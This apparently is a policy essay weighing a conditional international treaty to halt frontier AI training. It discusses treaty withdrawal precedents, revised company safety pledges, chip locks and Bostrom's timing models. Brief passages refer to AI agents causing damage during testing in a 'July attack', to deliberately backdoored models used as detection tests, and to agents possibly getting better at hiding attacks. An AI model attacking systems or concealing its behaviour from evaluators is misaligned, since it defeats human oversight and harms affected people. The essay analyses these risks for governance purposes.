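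The other parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty never formally agreed on whether North Korea's withdrawal was valid. The IAEA referred the case to the UN Security Council in February 2003, but the Council imposed no sanctions until North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. Scher and colleagues conclude that the consequences were not enough to stop the program. North Korea cheated while it was a member, then withdrew when inspectors came too close. But it was an isolated dictatorship with little trade to lose, and no other party had left the treaty by the end of 2025.

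Five stable democracies gave notice between June and August 2025 that they were leaving the 1997 landmine ban, which forbids its parties to use, stockpile or produce antipersonnel mines. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland had joined between 2003 and 2012, when a Russian invasion seemed remote. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, their governments decided that they might need mines to defend their borders. The withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026.

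This is a worrying precedent for a conditional halt. These countries gave up little by promising not to use mines when war was unlikely, and they left the treaty as a war in which the promise would matter became more likely. They withdrew lawfully and openly, and faced criticism but no serious penalty. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in, so the threat did not make withdrawal inevitable.

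The comparison is weaker in one respect. These countries' governments believed mines would make them safer from the danger they feared, whereas more frontier training would add to the danger that triggers a halt. A government that mainly feared AI itself would therefore have reason to stay in the treaty, but one that mainly feared a rival with better AI would be in much the same position as Finland.

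### Promises that companies revised

AI companies have also made conditional promises, and some have since weakened them. One of the clearest was in the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. PC Gamer quotes the policy as requiring Anthropic "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outpaced its safety procedures.

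Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, replaced this with narrower promises. Anthropic will delay development as needed if it has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will also delay if all competitors with such models can show that they have contained catastrophic risk and Anthropic has not yet matched them. Neither promise applies if a careless competitor is close behind. In April, Anthropic clarified that it might pause in other cases. In the July version, it wrote that it "would strongly consider pausing" in those cases, which leaves the decision open.

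The main reason the new policy gives is the rival effect described above. If one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen.

Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. Its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Government action had been slow. Some of the strictest protections might also be impossible for one company, since a RAND report had described the highest of its security standards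 for model weights as "currently not possible".

thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some concluded such promises from AI companies were worthless. The company's argument about rivals is still reasonable, because a pause by one laboratory sets that laboratory back more and achieves less when the others continue. But this was just as true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise.

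In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI reserved the right to "adjust" its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective. OpenAI itself decides whether it has met these conditions. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the new framework singled out the clause allowing adjustments.

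The same framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a model that reaches a "Critical" capability until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet the standard for that level. This requirement came close to a real test in August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in Astra, an upcoming model. It had reached this conclusion only the night before.

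OpenAI paused internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security rules and let the others continue. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, as the framework required. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model met the threshold.

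OpenAI's response is better evidence for conditional promises than Anthropic's revision, because OpenAI acted on doubt instead of waiting for proof, did so within a day, and gave something up to keep its promise. But the company declared the trigger, chose the safeguards and decided which work could go on. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August that OpenAI was also rewriting the framework at the same time, and that its new monitoring had a computing overhead of about 20%. A company can probably tolerate that overhead, but a full stop of unknown length would be a much harder test of its promise.

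Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lists the capabilities of other public models as one consideration in deciding whether to release a model that people could misuse. If those models are similarly capable and have few protections, the added risk from Google's release is likely to be low. The framework also warns that some protections work for society only if all relevant organizations provide similar ones. The reasoning about added risk is sound, but if every company follows it, the least careful one lowers the standard for all.

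A treaty would remove much of this excuse because it would bind rivals too. Anthropic's policy recommends that third parties decide which frontier developers must justify their safety and whether their arguments are adequate. The companies' record is therefore a strong argument against relying on voluntary promises until a working treaty exists, but a fairly weak one against the treaty itself. It also shows that pressure to weaken a promise can start before anyone has to keep it. Anthropic rewrote its policy when it expected the duty to become burdensome, and governments might likewise try to amend or leave a halt treaty as the trigger approaches.

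### Forbidding exit and lengthening notice

The most direct remedy is a clause that bars withdrawal after the trigger. The landmine convention has a similar clause. Withdrawal normally takes effect after six months, but a state that is in an armed conflict at that point remains a party until the conflict ends. This kept Ukraine from lawfully withdrawing with its neighbors. Ukraine still thought it needed the mines to survive, so in July 2025 it notified the UN that it was suspending the convention, a step the text does not provide for.

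A ban on leaving after the trigger also gives governments a reason to leave just before it. In the time budget given earlier, 46 days pass between the first report to a government and the declaration. A state that gave notice on the day of the report would be free 44 days after the declaration if the treaty required three months' notice, and 319 days after it if the treaty required a year's. The treaty could prevent this by freezing all withdrawals, including those already under way, as soon as an institute raises an alarm. Drafters should also learn from North Korea and make a suspended notice lapse completely.

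Both rules would make skeptical governments less willing to sign, because a government that fears a false alarm would want to be able to leave after one. A fixed time limit on the ban, such as two years, would reduce that fear, and so would the right to demand an early retest.

Countries can also pass domestic laws that make withdrawal harder. American presidents have withdrawn from treaties without asking Congress, but a law passed in December 2023 forbids the president from leaving NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. A US law implementing a halt treaty could contain the same rule. This would help prevent a new president from leaving the treaty to resume training against the wishes of Congress, although the Supreme Court has never decided whether Congress can restrict withdrawal this way.

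### Agreeing on penalties in advance

A penalty deters a government only if the government expects to suffer it. In the example with 90% detection, a government that thinks others are only 50% likely to punish it has an expected penalty of 36 instead of 72. The total falls to 66, so the government cheats.

The United States and China would have reason to doubt each other's threats of sanctions, because sanctions would also hurt the country that imposed them. The treaty could make penalties apply automatically unless the parties vote to stop them, as with the return of sanctions on Iran. But that case also shows that powerful states can refuse to enforce penalties they cannot block by veto.

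Deposits would avoid some of this problem, because confiscating them costs the other parties nothing. Each party could place money or other assets with a neutral country, which would keep them if the party cheated or left during a halt. To replace the penalty in the example, though, the deposit would have to be worth 80% of what a government could gain by continuing to train. For the United States or China, that might be hundreds of billions of dollars. Someone would also still have to rule on whether the party had cheated.

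### MIRI's withdrawal terms

MIRI's draft agreement is designed to make withdrawal pointless. As Scher and colleagues describe it, the agreement has unlimited duration, and a party may withdraw for the usual "supreme interests" reason with 12 months' notice. During that year, the party must help inspectors certify that it will be unable to develop or run dangerous AI. It must either move its AI chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment abroad, under control approved by the executive council, or make them permanently inoperable. Leaving would not protect it from the sanctions or attacks that the draft allows against non-members.

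In the formula, a departing state would lose the means of obtaining *G* and remain exposed to *S*. Scher and colleagues write that these terms go beyond what they found in earlier withdrawal clauses.

An American or Chinese government determined to resume training would be unlikely to ship its chips abroad first. The rule would still be useful, because keeping the chips would visibly break the agreement months before the notice expired. The other parties would then have time to respond and a legal basis for doing so, which lawful withdrawal normally removes.

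The draft is weakest in how it responds to violations. In the executive council, the United States and China could each veto a ruling against themselves or a surprise inspection of their own sites. To get around this, the draft lets each party take protective action alone, and the council reviews it afterwards. A threat to attack data centers might be believable against a small state, but between two nuclear powers, either the threat would not be believed or carrying it out could start a war. Scher and colleagues state the threat openly because they think clear incentives deter better and written limits help prevent misuse.

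### Building the limit into the chips

Scher and colleagues also mention technical barriers that their draft does not require. American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's chip clusters that let either side shut them down permanently. New chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep working, so a country's chips would stop if it withdrew. Parties could place important data centers in third countries, which could seize them.

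These methods lower *G* directly. If a government can leave without a penalty, fear of catastrophe is enough to keep it in the treaty only if its gain from training falls from 100 to below 30. A license that expired every month could do this, since a departing country would have at most a month of computing left on its licensed chips.

However, older chips would keep working. If the world's AI computing capacity doubled every year and every new chip had a lock, locked chips would provide half the capacity after one year and seven-eighths after three. The locks would therefore have to go into production early in the dormant period. Scher and colleagues expect secure mechanisms of this kind to take another two to five years to develop, though retrofitting chips that governments already track might take only one or two.

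Governments may find the chip locks more alarming than the treaty itself. A foreign-controlled switch could turn off AI systems in hospitals and banks along with the forbidden training, and hackers might learn to use it. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in its H20 chip, which suggests Beijing might resist a proposal to install them deliberately. Licenses seem easier to accept than switches, because a country whose license was not renewed would have some weeks to object or negotiate before its chips stopped working.

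## Whether to wait for a trigger at all

Penalties, withdrawal clauses and chip locks are worth creating only if governments should wait for a trigger. PauseAI, MIRI and ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, want an international halt that doesn't depend on a test result. The Existential Risk Observatory and Wagman want governments to agree now to stop if danger appears. President Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson want no agreed halt.

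### The three policies on the same terms

Suppose there is a 5% chance that frontier training over the next year would lead to loss of control, and that a halt would prevent this at a cost of one unit. Let *D* be the cost of losing control, in the same units. Suppose also that the trigger would catch 90% of real dangers but have a 43% chance of causing a needless general halt during the year, like the majority vote among three institutes in the earlier example. The expected costs are then:

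- 1 for a halt now
- 0.05 × (0.9 + 0.1*D*) + 0.95 × 0.43, or about 0.45 + 0.005*D*, for a halt on a trigger
- 0.05*D* for no halt

If a halt does 1 unit of harm and losing control does 50, the expected harm is 1 unit for stopping now, about 0.7 for waiting for a trigger, and 2.5 for never stopping.

| Chance of losing control without a halt | No halt is cheapest if *D* is | Waiting for a trigger is cheapest if *D* is | Halting now is cheapest if *D* is |
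|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | below 48 | 48 to 565 | above 565 |
| 5% | below 10 | 10 to 109 | above 109 |
| 20% | below 3 | 3 to 24 | above 24 |

As with the voting rules, the choice depends largely on how bad losing control would be. Better tests strengthen the case for waiting. If the trigger missed 5% of real dangers instead of 10%, waiting would still have the lowest expected loss until *D* reached about 218. The example leaves out the cost of audits during the dormant period and the chance that a halt fails.

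### The case for stopping now

Drafters would have to set the trigger below the point at which training becomes dangerous, which nobody has identified. In a personal essay, *The Three Filters*, Alex Amadori of ControlAI argues that most strategies for superintelligence would lead to war, extinction or permanent dictatorship even if governments carried them out. In *Alex Amadori's Shortform*, he also objects to plans that restrict only the release of powerful AI, because he thinks governments must restrict its development worldwide. The July attack supports this objection, since the agents did their damage while OpenAI was testing them. A conditional treaty would restrict development, but probably only after a company had built a dangerous system.

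Someone can accept that the line is unknown without expecting to cross it soon. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview recorded in July, the philosopher Toby Ord said transformative AI was probably a decade away. He still warned against using uncertainty as a reason to carry on as usual, and he thought a ban on superintelligence and a treaty between the United States and China were both possible.

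Pause advocates also fear that a promise to pause only after a trigger gives companies and governments an excuse not to pause now. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option to slow or pause frontier development. ControlAI's *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI* pointed out that this committed the company to nothing, and told readers, "Do not take deliberately vague statements as wins." It quoted Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who said on CNN about the company's technology, "We're going to keep building it."

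Anthropic's post was somewhat more specific than this criticism suggests. According to Futurism, the company wrote that a meaningful pause would require leading laboratories in several countries to agree "to stop under the same conditions". Such an agreement is close to a conditional halt, but Anthropic didn't name the conditions.

The same dispute arose in 2023, when AI companies began to publish scaling policies that promised a pause if safeguards fell behind model capabilities. Critics thought that companies liked these policies because nobody had to stop yet, and that each company could keep arguing that it was not yet time to pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, replied in *RSPs are pauses done right* that a pause is easier to win and to keep if people know what would end it. Paul Christiano also supported scaling policies, but thought that a well-enforced global pause would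 reduce the risk further if the world united behind it.

The companies' later conduct supports both sides. Anthropic weakened its promise before having to keep it, while OpenAI restricted work on Astra within a day of concluding that the model might have reached a critical threshold. A promise seems most likely to serve as an excuse when it states no condition, since nobody can then show that it is time to act on it.

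Waiting may also make a halt more harmful, which can give governments a reason to wait even longer. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while describing a possible market of $30 trillion. If pension funds buy those shares, a halt will hurt many people who have never worked in AI. In the example with a 5% risk, a government that thinks losing control is 150 times as bad as a halt should stop now. If the harm from a halt doubles before the government acts, the ratio falls to 75 and the same government should wait for a trigger, even though the danger is unchanged.

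The usual argument against an immediate halt is that it has too little support. It has some backing in Congress, where Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September to ban superintelligence. But Trump rejected even a slowdown that month, and Johnson opposed a moratorium. The limited support for slower progress could also be a problem for a conditional treaty. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals were poorly received outside his company, even though he expressly rejected a pause in November.

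MIRI's researchers acknowledge that the immediate halt they propose would forgo useful AI, end the United States' technological lead, and create some risk of authoritarian rule. They accept these drawbacks because they consider the race to superintelligence more dangerous.

Some views fall between these two. A contributor to the blog Planned Obsolescence wanted to "slow down AI development starting now" and slow it further later, with a pause before anyone trained a model that could make humans obsolete. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, wants governments to build "the brakes" so that they can use them if stronger evidence appears (*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, 2026).

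Both camps could work together on ways to halt training. But a commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI* argued that they would disagree about whether to wait for clear signs that things are going very wrong, because by then a halt may no longer be possible. An early trigger would partly address this problem but cause more false alarms.

### The case against any agreed halt

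The most developed scholarly case comes from the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organizations adopt new methods slowly. They regard catastrophic loss of control as speculative, meaning nobody yet knows whether the risk is above zero. They would prepare society to withstand many kinds of failure rather than restrict who may develop AI. They argue that such restrictions would concentrate AI in a few hands and make a failure there more damaging.

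Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt forecasts of sudden mass unemployment. It offers less reassurance about an accident inside a laboratory, where a new model can have access to thousands of chips before any customer adopts it. Narayanan and Kapoor could still reasonably see the attack on Hugging Face as an ordinary security failure with ordinary remedies.

The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) relied on the record since the 2023 open letter, noting that three years later humans were still around and American unemployment was 4.3%. This is evidence against predictions of disaster by 2026, but only weak evidence against smaller or later risks. If you initially thought the risk of catastrophe over those three years was equally likely to be 3% or zero, three years without one should lower your probability that it was 3% only from 50% to about 49%.

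Another objection is that governments or leading companies would misuse a standing power to halt training. R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026) described the bill as a plan for "comprehensive government control over AI and advanced computation". David Sacks, a Trump adviser who shaped the administration's hands-off approach, worries about the effect on new companies. In October he wrote that Anthropic's draft bill, with its threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", though he thought some of its ideas might be reasonable for true frontier companies (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)).

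Sacks has a point about fixed thresholds. At the price trend given earlier, the cost of a fixed-size training run halves about every two years, so more small companies can afford one. But as algorithms improve, a run of that size also produces a more capable model. A treaty that stops training only at or beyond the highest capability level reached so far would spare most new companies, because the limit would move with the frontier.

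The leading companies' motives are a fair concern too. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a share sale at a valuation near $1 trillion days before its June post. Karpf grants that Amodei's worry may be genuine but asks why the industry should police itself. That objection supports creating a public authority, which is part of what the treaty proposes.

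Governments may intervene in AI development even if lawmakers refuse to create a specific legal power to do so. A law with a defined trigger, a time limit and a right to a hearing could give companies more protection than the improvised order against Fable 5 did.

Carlsmith takes the danger of concentrated power more seriously than many supporters of a halt do. A domestic regulator can approve a company's next model without owning any models, much as aviation regulators certify aircraft they don't build. He finds no equally neutral regulator between rival countries. If an American laboratory needed an international body to approve its next training run, its safety case might contain the company's most valuable methods, and the United States would expect those methods to leak if Chinese officials sat on that body. China would have the same worry about its own secrets. This could push governments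 toward a single shared project, which would put enormous power in one place. A treaty that only stops training avoids much of this problem until somebody wants to resume.

Opponents also argue that slowing down would help China. Johnson gave this reason in September, and Trump cited Chinese competition that weekend. Saunders (2026) reports in *AIPolitics 29* that Sacks told Amodei, "go ahead, you guys are the frontier". The argument is strong against a pause by American companies alone, but weaker against a treaty that also binds China, unless China can cheat more easily or would catch up during the halt.

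Carlsmith's example shows when mutual restraint would serve both countries. Suppose your country puts the chance of extinction at 50% if it alone races to superintelligence, 60% if its rival gets there first, and 10% if neither rushes. A future your country dominates is worth 100, a shared future is worth *V*, and extinction is worth 0. If the rival holds back, racing is worth 50% × 100 = 50 and restraint is worth 90% × *V*, so restraint is better if *V* is more than about 56. If your country expects the rival to race, it may do better to race as well.

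Game theorists call a situation like this a stag hunt, where each side does best by cooperating as long as the other does too. Carlsmith therefore warns that assuming a rival will cheat can be self-fulfilling. He also notes that this logic fails if one government doesn't believe in the risk. A public trigger could help both governments change their expectations at the same time.

*Contra Leicht on AI pauses* quotes one critic, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht, as saying that even people who care only about catastrophe "should oppose the notion of a pause". It replies that Leicht offers these people milder policies, but many of them want a pause because they think milder policies will fail.

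### Whether time is worth more later

Supporters of the surgical pause wanted to stop late, when researchers would have advanced models to study. In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), Belrose used the same reasoning against any pause. She wrote that before GPT-3 in 2020, alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to test and spent much of their time on theory and philosophical argument. She also thought that alignment and capabilities were almost inseparable, so stopping work on one would hold back the other.

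In 2023, Amodei saw little use for extra time. He now uses similar reasoning to argue for slowing down, because current models give researchers something to study. The July attack and the faster progress since the summer made this urgent for him. He still opposes a halt because he wants democracies to stay ahead of authoritarian states, expects great benefits from AI, and believes that developers can build it safely. He wrote about this last belief in November, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

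That is a conditional promise, and Anthropic judges whether the condition is met. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The timing argument doesn't depend on this optimism, though. If current models are so informative, researchers could study them during a halt as well as during a slowdown.

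Nick Bostrom (2026), the philosopher whose 2014 book made superintelligence a widely discussed risk, goes further in favoring a late delay. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he distinguishes the period before a system with general human-level abilities exists from the period between its completion and full release. He expects safety research to advance very fast for the first weeks or months after completion, because researchers can then study the real system and use it to help them. Progress would stay fast for perhaps another year, then slow as the easier problems run out. He therefore advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should complete the system quickly and release it slowly. In some of his scenarios, the best choice is to speed up development to reach this productive period sooner.

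A halt also can't last forever, so it matters when it starts. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with 1% of the leaders' compute could reach the level where the leaders stopped in about four and a half years. He expects research to slow during a halt, but doubts that governments could verify a research ban for decades.

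Suppose the danger line is at ten times today's effective compute. If the leaders stop now, the secret project must become 1,000 times more efficient to cross the line, which takes about 80 months. If they continue, they reach the line in about 11 months, given the growth in compute described earlier. If they then stop, the secret project needs another 53 months, for a total of 64.

Halting now would therefore hold off the dangerous system 16 months longer. But researchers would spend those 80 months on today's models, whereas a later halt would give them 53 months with models close to the line. The later halt produces more safety research if each month is at least 1.5 times as productive as a month spent on today's models, even if the 11 months before it count for nothing. Bostrom's account of a burst of progress suggests this is plausible, but nobody has measured it. The example also assumes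 that the trigger stops the leaders exactly at the line, an assumption pause advocates reject.

Bostrom's basic models similarly favor late delay, because they place the risk of AI catastrophe at the system's launch and so treat studying it beforehand as safe. But the July attack happened during testing. If keeping a dangerous system for study carried a 1% risk of catastrophe each month, a year of study would carry a risk of about 11%. Governments would have to subtract that from any safety the study gained.

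### How long a delay is worth

Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure most of what kills them. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and would have 1,400 if their yearly risk of death stayed at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If the only choice were to launch now or never, launching would increase their life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone was below 97%, because a 3% chance of 1,400 years averages out to 42 years, which is more than 40.

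Governments can also wait while AI becomes safer. In Bostrom's model, waiting is worthwhile as long as the fall in AI risk saves more expected life than ordinary deaths take away. The best delay in years is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m* + *r*)/(*m* − *n*)],

where *p* is the initial risk of catastrophe, *r* is the continuous rate at which safety work reduces it, and *m* and *n* are the yearly death rates before and after superintelligence. Bostrom sets *m* at 1/40, or 2.5%, and *n* at 1/1,400. If the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch at once.

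| Initial risk | Risk falls by 1% a year | By 10% a year | By 50% a year | By 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No delay | No delay | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | No delay | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | No delay | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

Long delays are worthwhile only when the initial risk is high and safety improves at a moderate speed. A long delay isn't needed if safety improves quickly, because the safety work is soon done, and if safety improves very slowly, people die during the wait for little gain.

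The result depends heavily on *m*, and on whose lives count. Carlsmith thinks 2.5% is too high for *m*, since about 60 million of the world's 8 billion people, or 0.75%, die each year. He also gives great weight to future generations, for whom the main risk of waiting is that something other than AI destroys civilization first. He puts that risk at roughly 0.1% a year. With an initial AI risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, Bostrom's formula gives very different answers for these rates.

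| Cost of waiting | Yearly rate | Best delay |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths of existing people, Bostrom's figure | 2.5% | 8 months |
| Deaths of existing people, Carlsmith's figure | 0.75% | 11 years |
| Destruction of civilization by other causes, Carlsmith's figure | 0.1% | 29 years |

The last row assumes that safe superintelligence would remove the other dangers completely. The second row overstates the delay somewhat, because the death rate among people alive today will rise as they age. Carlsmith supports at least a few years of delay, perhaps considerably more, and doubts that safety research would continue at a steady pace for decades.

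Bostrom deliberately left future generations out of the analysis in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and wrote in the LessWrong discussion of the paper that he would not argue that its standpoint was the correct one. The paper says effective anti-aging medicine could make a much longer delay worthwhile, but gives no probability that such medicine will arrive without superintelligence. Amodei's hope for rapid cures could therefore support waiting, if existing or specialized systems can do most of the work of developing them.

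Bostrom also examined a case that resembles a conditional treaty. In his model, nobody knows how dangerous the finished system is, and researchers test it repeatedly as safety improves. The best policy is to launch sooner after good results and later after bad ones, rather than on a fixed date. But the tests in this model are weak, since a system with a 20% chance of causing catastrophe passes any one test 80% of the time.

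Bostrom doubts that governments would run a long halt well. A pause that comes too early may discredit later ones, an exemption for national security may put AI under military control, and a temporary halt may become permanent. He is more open to a short, conditional halt. If dangerous systems were near and American and Chinese projects were equally advanced, he suggests, both countries might suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors checked that their biggest AI centers were idle.

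### What evidence would change people's minds

Several of these disagreements are about facts that governments could investigate during the dormant period.

| Factual question | A useful test | Who should reconsider |
|---|---|---|
| Would institutes notice the danger in time? | Developers secretly train models to misbehave, and institutes try to find them | Pause advocates if institutes find nearly all; supporters of a trigger if they miss many |
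| Does safety research work better on newer models? | Researchers check how many recent findings they could have made on older models | Supporters of a later halt if the answer is most of them |
| Could China or the United States train in secret? | Each country hides a small practice run, and the other's inspectors look for it | Opponents who cite China if inspectors find it; supporters of any treaty if they don't |
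| Was the July attack an ordinary security failure? | Outside evaluators watch whether similar attacks recur after companies repair their safeguards | People who call the risk speculative if attacks recur |

None of these tests would be conclusive. A model that institutes have trained to misbehave may be easier to catch than one that learned to misbehave on its own. A period without attacks could also mean that agents had become better at hiding. Still, a side that would accept no result as evidence against its view should explain why. Carlsmith similarly asks people who dismiss loss of control what would change their minds, and what they would then think of restraint.

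Other disagreements would remain even if everyone had the same facts. An 80-year-old may reasonably accept more AI risk for the chance of a cure than a 20-year-old would. People who care mainly about those now alive will accept less delay than people who give equal weight to future generations. Governments also differ on how much risk of extinction they would accept to avoid living under a rival's rules, and citizens differ on how much inspection they would tolerate to reduce that risk. Better tests can show how dangerous each choice is, but voters and governments still have to decide how much danger to accept.
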